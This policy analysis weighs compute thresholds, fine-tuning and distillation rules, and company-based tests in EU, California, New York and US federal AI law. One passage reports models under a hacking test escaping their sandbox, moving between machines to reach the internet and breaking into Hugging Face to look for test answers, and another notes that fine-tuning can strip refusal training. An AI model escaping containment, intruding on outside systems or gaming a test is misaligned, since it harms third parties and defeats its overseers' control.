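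There are also good practical reasons to leave inference out. A model's total inference compute depends on how many customers it attracts, so a threshold on it would mostly measure popularity, and the developer could not know the figure before release. A limit on the compute used for each answer would be more relevant to risk, but enforcing it would require someone to monitor what users ask the model to do. Ansari warns that such monitoring intrudes on privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs. It could easily break the promise not to inspect consumers' private use of AI.

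A more modest fix is to keep the training threshold and require developers to test covered models with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. This would give a more accurate picture of those models, but it would miss any model that stays below the threshold and becomes dangerous only with heavy inference. Transformer conceded the problem in 2024, after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. It proposed either counting inference compute or adding a clause for models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold, though it called the second option "a bit of a fudge".

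### Frontier models below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some of these were at the frontier.

Defenders of the threshold expected the next generation of leading models to cross it, and regulators to examine them when they did. Three years after Biden's order, some leading models had still not crossed it. The disclosure doesn't refute the broader claim that compute and capability go together, since those Claude models may well have used more compute than nearly every other model in the world. The problem is that the threshold, which was supposed to sit below all the frontier models, is now above some of them.

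California's SB 53 requires a large company with even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework. But the law's transparency reports, and most of its categories of critical safety incident, cover only models above that threshold. If the company's leading product is below it, the company could release that product without any legal duty to report on it. AB 1's threshold would also cover models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

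Outsiders can in principle check how much compute a developer used, if a cloud company or a regulator has the right to look at chip use. In practice, the public learned whether these models were above the threshold because someone at the company chose to disclose it. Heim had already observed in 2024 that developers were publishing their training totals less often, probably for competitive reasons, and that most figures for recent models were estimates.

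McCandlish attributed a related finding, that the 10²⁶ threshold had left serious incidents out of scope, to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts. The Governor of California's press release announcing the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It lists recommendations for broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown.

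One recommendation is for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, this would remove the boundary and cover the startup with its 7-billion-parameter model. But a phrase in a press release is weak evidence of what legislators will do, and AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced less than three weeks later, keeps the compute threshold but lowers it.

The best-documented incident has little to do with compute. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that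 hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the test answers might be there.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials also concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. On KQED's reading, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if California had set its compute threshold at 10²⁰. Lowering the compute threshold alone would therefore not get such incidents reported; legislators would have to change the definition of harm and the exclusion for testing.

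### Large models that do one thing

A threshold can also cover too much, by including a model that took enormous computing power to train but can do only one kind of task. The usual examples are models for weather forecasting, driving, biology and product recommendation.

The compute used to train such models varies widely. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has a top speed of 275 trillion operations per second, so the total cannot be much above 2 × 10²² FLOP. Meta's researchers reported in 2024 that they had scaled up a recommendation model to roughly the training compute of GPT-3 and Llama 2, or several times 10²³ FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the formula took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

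Companies that build driving models rarely publish enough to estimate their training compute. Training one on 10,000 H100s for 60 days would use about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's higher threshold, and a large carmaker could easily afford it.

Most of these models would fall outside the current laws anyway because of how the laws define their scope. To count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, covers only foundation models, which developers must have designed for general output. The interim test in Biden's order had no such filter, and Heim quotes it as applying to "any model" above the threshold.

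| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | At most about 2 × 10²² | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Meta's recommendation model | Several times 10²³ | Outside, too narrow | Outside | Outside |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Probably outside, too narrow | Outside, too little compute | Covered by the lower threshold for biology |
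| Driving model, 10,000 H100s for 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside, too narrow | Outside | Outside |
| The same driving model with ten times the compute | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Outside, too narrow | Outside, too narrow | Covered |

When rules cover narrow models by mistake, the cause is mostly their wording, and drafters have mostly fixed this. The distinction between narrow and general models may get harder to apply, because some driving and robotics companies now start with a general image-and-text model and train it further for their own purposes.

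In biology, even a narrow model can be dangerous. For this reason, Biden's order set its compute threshold for biology a thousand times lower than its general one. Evo 2 exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, as a precaution against misuse. Replacing some of the training data with the same number of DNA letters from those viruses would not have changed the FLOP count. The generality requirement that exempts a harmless driving model also exempts a biology model, whatever data it was trained on. Since the order was revoked, neither the EU nor these three states have had a separate compute threshold for biology.

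A compute threshold can also cover older general models that are no longer at the frontier. By late 2026 Llama 3.1 405B was far behind the best models, but its training compute will always keep it above the EU's threshold.

### How low should the line be?

A lower compute threshold covers more of the dangerous models and more of the harmless ones. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends on what happens to the models it covers.

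Take some invented numbers. Suppose 14 of the models that developers release in a year are dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁶ covers 20 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10²⁵ covers 100 models, including 12 of the dangerous ones. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches four more dangerous models and burdens 76 more harmless ones, and it still misses two. If catching a dangerous model is worth B and covering any model costs c, the move pays when

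4 × B > 80 × c

or when c is less than a twentieth of B. If coverage means a notification that costs $20,000 to prepare, the 80 additional models cost $1.6 million in all, or $400,000 for each dangerous one found. That would be a bargain. If coverage means waiting for a permit, and the delay costs each developer $20 million, each dangerous model found costs $400 million, and reasonable people will disagree about whether to pay it.

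Defenders of thresholds have this difference in mind when they reply to Hooker that compute should only trigger a closer look. Heim describes the threshold as a trigger for further evaluation and thinks it should not determine by itself which rules apply to a model. Transformer proposes a two-stage system in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and the government restricts only those that fail. The first stage can use a crude measure because the second corrects its mistakes.

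The reply answers the complaint about harmless models if the first stage imposes little burden and a model can be exempted from the second. The EU comes close to this, since a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 gives developers no way to do this, but its duties for a small frontier developer are light enough that this hardly matters. The reply fits the FRONTIER Act less well. The Act would require large developers to register, so the threshold would help decide, before anyone had tested a model, who needs the government's permission.

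The reply that the threshold only triggers a closer look doesn't answer the complaint about missed models, because nobody looks closely at a model that never crosses it. Catching those models requires another mechanism, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent. If the threshold is only a trigger, its defenders should also want it fairly low, since a false alarm then does little harm. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is therefore an odd choice in 2026, when some frontier models fall below it.

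The threshold could be lowered, since the student, the hospital and the startup all stay far below even 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering it enough to cover biology models would burden everyone else much more. A general threshold that covered Evo 2 would be only about 26 times the compute of the startup's training run, and one that covered small drug-discovery models such as MegaSyn would probably cover the student too.

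## When does adapting an existing model become covered training?

Most developers today adapt a model that somebody else trained, as the hospital did with its clinical notes. The hospital's finished model depends on both its own fine-tuning and the original developer's pre-training, which took about 150,000 times as much compute. A law could count this inherited compute toward the hospital's total or ignore it.

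The law can't simply count all or none of the compute that an adapted model inherits from the original. If it counted all of it, a hobbyist who spent an evening fine-tuning a freely available model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would legally be a frontier developer. If it counted none, a company could build a very strong model on top of someone else's and have no duties, because its own training used little compute.

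### What goes into the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run. The laws require counting other compute too. Under the most detailed rules, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

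Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, according to the codified text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the version Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, repeats this provision almost word for word.

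| Compute spent on | EU, for the 10²⁵ threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
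| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of merged or reused parameters | Counts | Counts for a model that the developer modifies; merging not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned; New York repealed a clause on it |

A large training run that fails outright presumably doesn't count in Europe either if nobody reuses its parameters, because only what the engineers learned remains.

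Generating synthetic data can add a lot of compute to the total. Suppose a developer uses a model with 200 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best tenth, and trains a new 100-billion-parameter model on it. Writing the text needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the remaining trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The European total is therefore 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the training alone. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell from other public data, so the total would fall to 6 × 10²³ FLOP if the developer made all the generated text public. In California, the developer could argue that only the 6 × 10²³ FLOP used for training counts, whether or not the text is public.

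For the lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters, so compute used to generate data probably doesn't count toward it.

Under the European guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model from the start of the large pre-training run, even after release, as work on the same model rather than the creation of a new one. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, and the provider must notify the Commission. According to Cooley, later training can similarly push a model over the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's law even if pre-training did not.

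### Inherited compute in California and New York

SB 53 counts inherited compute when deciding whether a model is a frontier model, but not when deciding whether a person is a frontier developer. The hobbyist's fine-tuned model is a frontier model because its total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The hobbyist has used almost none, and so has no duties.

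That is the natural reading, but a lawyer could argue that the original run's compute also counts for whoever modifies the model, because the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes that run. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether this brings them under New York's law. New York's regulator might settle the question using its broad power to make rules, but California gave its agency no similar power.

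The natural reading protects hobbyists but leaves a large gap. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a second uses another 6 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The resulting model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, so it is a frontier model. But neither laboratory has used more than 10²⁶, so neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on the model. New York might treat the two as one developer if they planned this together, because its law defines "person" to include groups acting in concert.

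### The European one-third rule

In Europe, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a simpler test, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

C_mod > C_base / 3

The Commission chose a share over a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. Training on the same data takes more compute if the model is larger. If the modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters N is the same on both sides of the inequality and cancels out:

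6 × N × D_new > (6 × N × D_old) / 3, so D_new > D_old / 3

In effect, a firm becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The hospital used 100 million tokens. The original developer used 15 trillion, so the hospital would have needed more than 5 trillion to become a provider.

For a base model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 240,000 times the compute of the hospital's job. Crossing it would cost about $14 million in chip time at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Because the base model is above the threshold for systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model poses systemic risk too, and the modifier would have the resulting heavier duties.

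For a base model of 10²³ FLOP, the threshold is only 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A firm could cross it by training a 7-billion-parameter model on one trillion more tokens, for example to make it fluent in a language the original developer neglected. That takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about $58,000 of chip time. The firm would have only the basic duties, and only for its own changes. It would document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data.

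According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The evidence mostly supports this. Heim and Koessler's figures put fine-tuning well below a third of pre-training compute in nearly every case, and the Commission believes that few current modifications reach that share. But the rule is most likely to cover ordinary firms when they work with small base models, and there are many of those. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. Some documentation is a modest burden for a firm spending $58,000 on training, but the firm still has to know about the rule.

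The rule doesn't apply to the original provider, as the law firm Orrick emphasizes in *EU Commission* (2025), so it can matter who modifies the model. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters. A customer who fine-tunes a model through its developer's online service never holds the parameters, and so may not count as the modifier.

### Where the one-third rule gives odd results

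A modifier needs to know how much compute the original developer used, and developers publish this less often than they once did. If the modifier can't find or estimate the figure, the Commission replaces the one-third line with a fixed number, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. For the hospital's base model, the line would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a factor of 63. The hospital would still be about 800 times below it, but the firm that added a trillion tokens to a 7-billion-parameter model would be over it, however large the original training run. That firm could therefore take on duties it would have avoided if the original developer had published its compute.

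The rule can also leave a model above 10²⁵ FLOP with no firm responsible for the systemic-risk duties. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵. The second firm isn't a provider because it used slightly less than a third of the original compute, and the original provider's own model is still below the threshold. If three firms modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original compute, the total would nearly double and none of the three would be a provider. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk if it learned about it. The gap is much narrower than California's, where two laboratories can each use almost 10²⁶ FLOP on the same model.

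A firm can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the European market, whoever builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider. A startup that overlooked this exclusion in the licence could take on a provider's duties for the whole model, including documentation that only the original developer can write.

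The one-third rule concerns models, but the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a firm that modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its provider, with new compliance requirements. This could apply to the hospital if it used its model to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. It would then have substantial duties because of the model's purpose, regardless of the 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning.

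### SB 1047's fixed line

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would then have had all the duties of a developer.

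For a base model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have been close to the European one, which is a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10²⁵. But for a base of 10²⁷, a modifier in Europe could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before becoming a provider, while SB 1047's threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵, or 3 per cent of the original compute. Which rule is better depends on its purpose. A share of the original compute is a reasonable way to judge whether the result is a new model. If the concern is instead what a well-funded company can add to a model, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training deserves attention however large the base was.

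The $10 million test would have added little. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the test would have exempted a company that used that much compute only if the price had fallen to 48 cents an hour or less.

The bill called lesser modifications "covered model derivatives" and made the original developer responsible for their risks. It listed unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10²⁵ operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, which is nearly all fine-tuning, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the category as including every fine-tuned version below the compute threshold. The omission was probably a drafting slip. The original developer would still have had to test for the risks of modifications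 in general, and the bill's definition of modifications included cheap fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### Distillation

Distillation is harder to define in a rule than fine-tuning because the new model may contain none of the old model's parameters. It acquires abilities from the old model by training on its outputs, which may look like any other text.

An early New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill tried to cover knowledge distillation, which it defined as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself, whatever it cost. Legislators later added the $5 million minimum, and the March 2026 amendment removed the clause.

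The definition would have been difficult to apply. A small model might match the larger one at programming and be far worse at everything else, and the bill didn't explain how much similarity was enough. The internet also contains a lot of text written by AI systems, so a developer that trains on ordinary web pages may unintentionally train on a larger model's output. A regulator would have had to know where the training data came from as well as how much compute the developer used.

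Without such a clause, a distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. In the earlier synthetic-data example, the 200-billion-parameter model that wrote the text might have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, none of which would appear in the European total of 4.6 × 10²⁴. But counting it would be worse for ordinary developers, because a startup that used a frontier model's answers to train a small program for sorting invoices would have the entire 10²⁶ FLOP added to its program's total.

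### Who should answer for a modified model?

The table applies four ways of counting compute to four cases, assuming that each modified model is general-purpose and offered to the public in the places concerned. The first column shows the result if a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP counted all inherited compute toward the modifier's total.

| What the modifier does | All inherited compute counts | SB 53 and RAISE Act, natural reading | EU one-third rule | SB 1047 |
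|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist adds 10¹⁹ FLOP to a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| Firm adds 4.2 × 10²² to a model of 10²³ | No duties | No duties | Basic duties | No duties |
| Laboratory adds 6 × 10²⁵ to a model of 6 × 10²⁵ | Frontier developer | No duties | Systemic-risk duties | Probably no duties |
| Laboratory adds 5 × 10²⁵ to a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer | No duties | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |

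California and New York currently exempt all four modifiers, including two laboratories that would be spending $69 million or more on chip time. The one-third rule gives sensible results for the hobbyist and the laboratories, but it creates some paperwork for the firm.

None of these rules deals with small modifications that make a model more dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that a developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and someone else might then undo that training. They also cite research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. As the hospital's case shows, fine-tuning can cost as little as $58, so a compute threshold low enough to cover such changes would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

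One answer is to leave the duties with the original developer, who would have to anticipate how others might modify the model. This helps spare ordinary developers, because the duties fall on a small group that generally has the money and expertise to meet them. It works best when the original developer keeps the parameters and sells fine-tuning as a service, since it can then refuse certain data or test the results. It works less well when the parameters are published, because the developer can test the effects of likely modifications beforehand but has no control afterwards.

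Williams and colleagues also warn that original developers can't foresee every modification, and may restrict their models too much if they are responsible for all of them. The hospital would then have no legal duties, but might not find a good model it was allowed to fine-tune. Williams and colleagues still expect some duties on original developers to be necessary. They would add voluntary guidance for everyone, and direct rules for modifiers only where modifications could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

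A share rule such as the Commission's covers the opposite case, in which a modifier does so much further training that the original developer can't reasonably be held responsible for the result. The Commission gives this as a reason for the rule. A threshold of one third may be too high for this purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that fine-tuning and similar improvements can add capabilities with far less compute than pre-training. A company that added 10 per cent to a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is too much to count as routine adaptation. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would cover that company, but it would also cover more firms that work with small models.

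A cost floor would solve that second problem. If a modifier became a provider only when it used more than a tenth of the original compute and also spent more than $10 million, the firm that spent $58,000 would be exempt. The company that added 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $14 million, would be right at the line. At $2 an hour, the floor alone corresponds to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 170,000 times the hospital's job. The floor is easy to check against an invoice. Like a share rule alone, it does not address cheap modifications.

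The remaining option is testing whether the model's abilities have changed. This comes closest to what matters, and it is the Commission's underlying principle; the one-third rule is only a stand-in for it. A tester could compare the two models' scores on dangerous tasks, or compare their answers question by question. A collection of studies from the EU's research service, JRC (2025), includes one on using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as new. But somebody would have to decide how large a change is significant, and serious testing would cost the hospital far more than its $58 of fine-tuning. If every modifier had to run the tests, ordinary developers would lose much of the protection that a compute threshold gives them. It would make more sense for a regulator to test a few widely used or suspicious models.

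## Would it be better to regulate by company or by measured capability?

A rule that applies to models has to specify whose compute counts toward a model's total and how much further training makes it a new model. A rule that applies to companies avoids most of these questions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a frontier AI law should apply to any company that spends enough on developing frontier systems, whichever models it trains. Ball now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover. Other writers would measure what each model can do and regulate the models with dangerous abilities.

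### The case for starting with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample clause that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This includes work on models that learn from broad data and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about a human level or above. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They think just five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

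Their main argument is that these companies change much more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047. A spending test would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its next model. Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, describes the basic intention behind President Biden's compute threshold as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government. If legislators want to reach particular companies, a test of companies is more direct.

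Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it might let a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge work with a weaker model that has it.

A company rule also simplifies reporting. Under a model rule, someone has to decide when an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly argues that it may be impractical to put each of several models that differ only by a little fine-tuning through the same requirements, so policymakers may prefer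 to regulate developers or whole families of models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American regulators supervise as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. The federal government is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI like those in finance. In the version Lawfare describes, its rules would bind every frontier developer, so it would also need to define "frontier developer".

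A company spending test would give ordinary developers certainty. The student, the hospital and the startup could tell that they were exempt without calculating their compute, and the hospital wouldn't need to find out how much compute went into the model it fine-tuned. The university consortium with 1,000 H100s could cross AB 1's compute threshold with about $14 million of chip time, but a $1 billion spending test would exempt it whatever it trained. A covered company would also know its status from its budget, early enough to take precautions before training starts.

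### Four ways to measure a company

Much depends on what the law measures. Take four invented companies:

- The new laboratory from earlier has earned $40 million in three years and spends $1.5 billion a year on frontier research. It has raised $4 billion, and investors value it at $15 billion.
- A lean laboratory has built a model close to the frontier on $80 million a year. It has little revenue, and investors value it at $2 billion.
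- A supermarket chain has $50 billion in revenue, a market value of $30 billion, and a $100 million budget for AI that predicts demand.
- A carmaker has $100 billion in revenue and a market value of $50 billion. It spends $2 billion a year of its own profits on driving models.

| Test | New laboratory | Lean laboratory | Supermarket chain | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
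| Over $1 billion a year on any AI research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Over $1 billion a year on frontier AI research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Valuation above $10 billion | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Over $1 billion raised for AI development | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Revenue is easy to audit, but it only measures how much a company sells. A revenue test alone would misclassify three of these four companies, which is why SB 53 pairs its revenue test with a compute threshold. Valuation is little better, because investors set a private company's value only when it raises money, and a fall in the stock market could release a public company from the law even if its research hadn't changed. A test based on capital raised classifies these four companies sensibly but would miss a company like Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising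 profits.

Spending on frontier research is the measure closest to the activity that worries legislators, but it is hard to define and to identify in a company's accounts. A laboratory may get discounted computing from a cloud company that has invested in it, pay its researchers partly in shares, or buy chips in one year and use them for five. The law would have to specify how to count each of these. The carmaker might also lose its exemption if it started training general-purpose models for its cars.

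Congress has already had to choose between these tests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft defined a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue, so the new laboratory would have had no duties as a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has no such minimum for frontier developers in general, but it makes spending on AI development a condition of its higher tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that tying coverage to research investment would spare smaller innovators. It would spare them the heavier duties, but a small company that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would still have the lightest ones.

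*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The $100 million is the company's total across all models, whereas SB 1047 applied the same figure to each model.

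### California's initiative 25-0034A1

A proposed California ballot measure used nearly all of these tests at once. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, set three requirements for a "Frontier AI Company", and a company had to meet all three. It had to do its main frontier AI research in California or have at least 100 people there working mainly on frontier AI. It had to control or develop an AI system above a capability threshold. And it had to meet at least two of six tests of scale:

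- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products or services
- training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI

A new state commission would have set the capability threshold and reviewed it at least once a year. Until the commission set the threshold, for up to 150 days after it started work, a system would have qualified by using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, by passing professional exams in at least three of five fields (including law, medicine and accounting), or by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

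The exam-based capability test was easy by 2026 standards. Even the general-purpose model that the hospital fine-tuned might have passed three of the exams. But a company had to meet all three requirements, and the hospital would have met none of the tests of scale. It and other small developers could therefore ignore the capability test.

The new laboratory would have met the tests for valuation, capital and research spending. The carmaker could have met those for research spending and staff. The interim capability test applied to "any system", general-purpose or not, so a driving model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have met it. The law would then have covered the carmaker only if enough of its Californian engineers worked on "frontier AI", a term the measure didn't define.

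The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly by fees and penalties on the companies it regulated. The office listed the number of regulated companies as an unknown. That number is normally easy to estimate under a company test, but here it also depended on a capability threshold that nobody had written yet.

The measure never went to a vote. It needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* reports that Alexander Oldham filed it on December 1, 2025, and could start collecting signatures on February 5, 2026. He withdrew it three weeks later, according to Hackeling's notice to county election officials, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026). SFist's *East Bay Man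 Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), drawing on an interview with Politico, reports that Oldham blamed intimidation by OpenAI.

### Small laboratories with strong models

The most serious problem with the company approach is that none of the five tests in the table covers a laboratory that builds strong models on a small budget. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost roughly $4.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek must have spent far more on staff and experiments. Still, the final training run comes to about one two-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold, which suggests that a company can build a strong model and stay well below the threshold.

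Regulating by company is harder when the company is foreign, because an American regulator may have no way to check its accounts. The California initiative would also have missed any foreign company that had no substantial research operation in the state. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* discusses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI that was released in July 2026 and scored near the top of industry benchmarks. The article argues for testing all models, whoever makes them, and suggests that access to the American market could depend on passing. A regulator can test Kimi K3 without knowing what Moonshot spent.

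Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, and the two write that "we do not have any very good answer". They would put much more money into protecting critical infrastructure. But they think the leading companies would still need their own rules, since new kinds of risk will probably appear there first.

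### What happens near the line

Sharp cut-offs can change how companies behave. French firms take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many stay just below that size. A laboratory spending $990 million a year on frontier research might likewise put off a project, or call it something else.

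A company's incentive to stay under a spending threshold depends on what the law requires of companies above it. If the duties cost $5 million a year, that is 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion research budget, and few laboratories would fall behind their rivals to save that much. At AB 1's threshold of $100 million, the same duties would cost 5 per cent of the budget. SB 27 has the higher threshold, but it would limit research itself, so companies would have a much stronger reason to stay under it. Averaging spending over several years, as the FRONTIER Act does, at least keeps one unusual year from deciding a company's status.

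Cut-offs can also affect acquisitions and investments. If the supermarket chain bought the new laboratory, the laboratory would move from SB 53's light duties to its heavy ones, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. A sale to Google would have the same legal effect but add less work, since Google already has people who do it. A minority investor usually doesn't gain control, so a laboratory that wants to keep its lighter duties has some reason to sell small stakes instead of the whole company.

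The law still has to count affiliates together. Otherwise a laboratory spending $1.8 billion could split into two companies spending $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and banking regulators already know how to disregard such splits, and that attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The initiative counted restructured companies together but made only affiliates "engaged in frontier AI development" jointly responsible, which would have spared a covered group's games or maps subsidiary.

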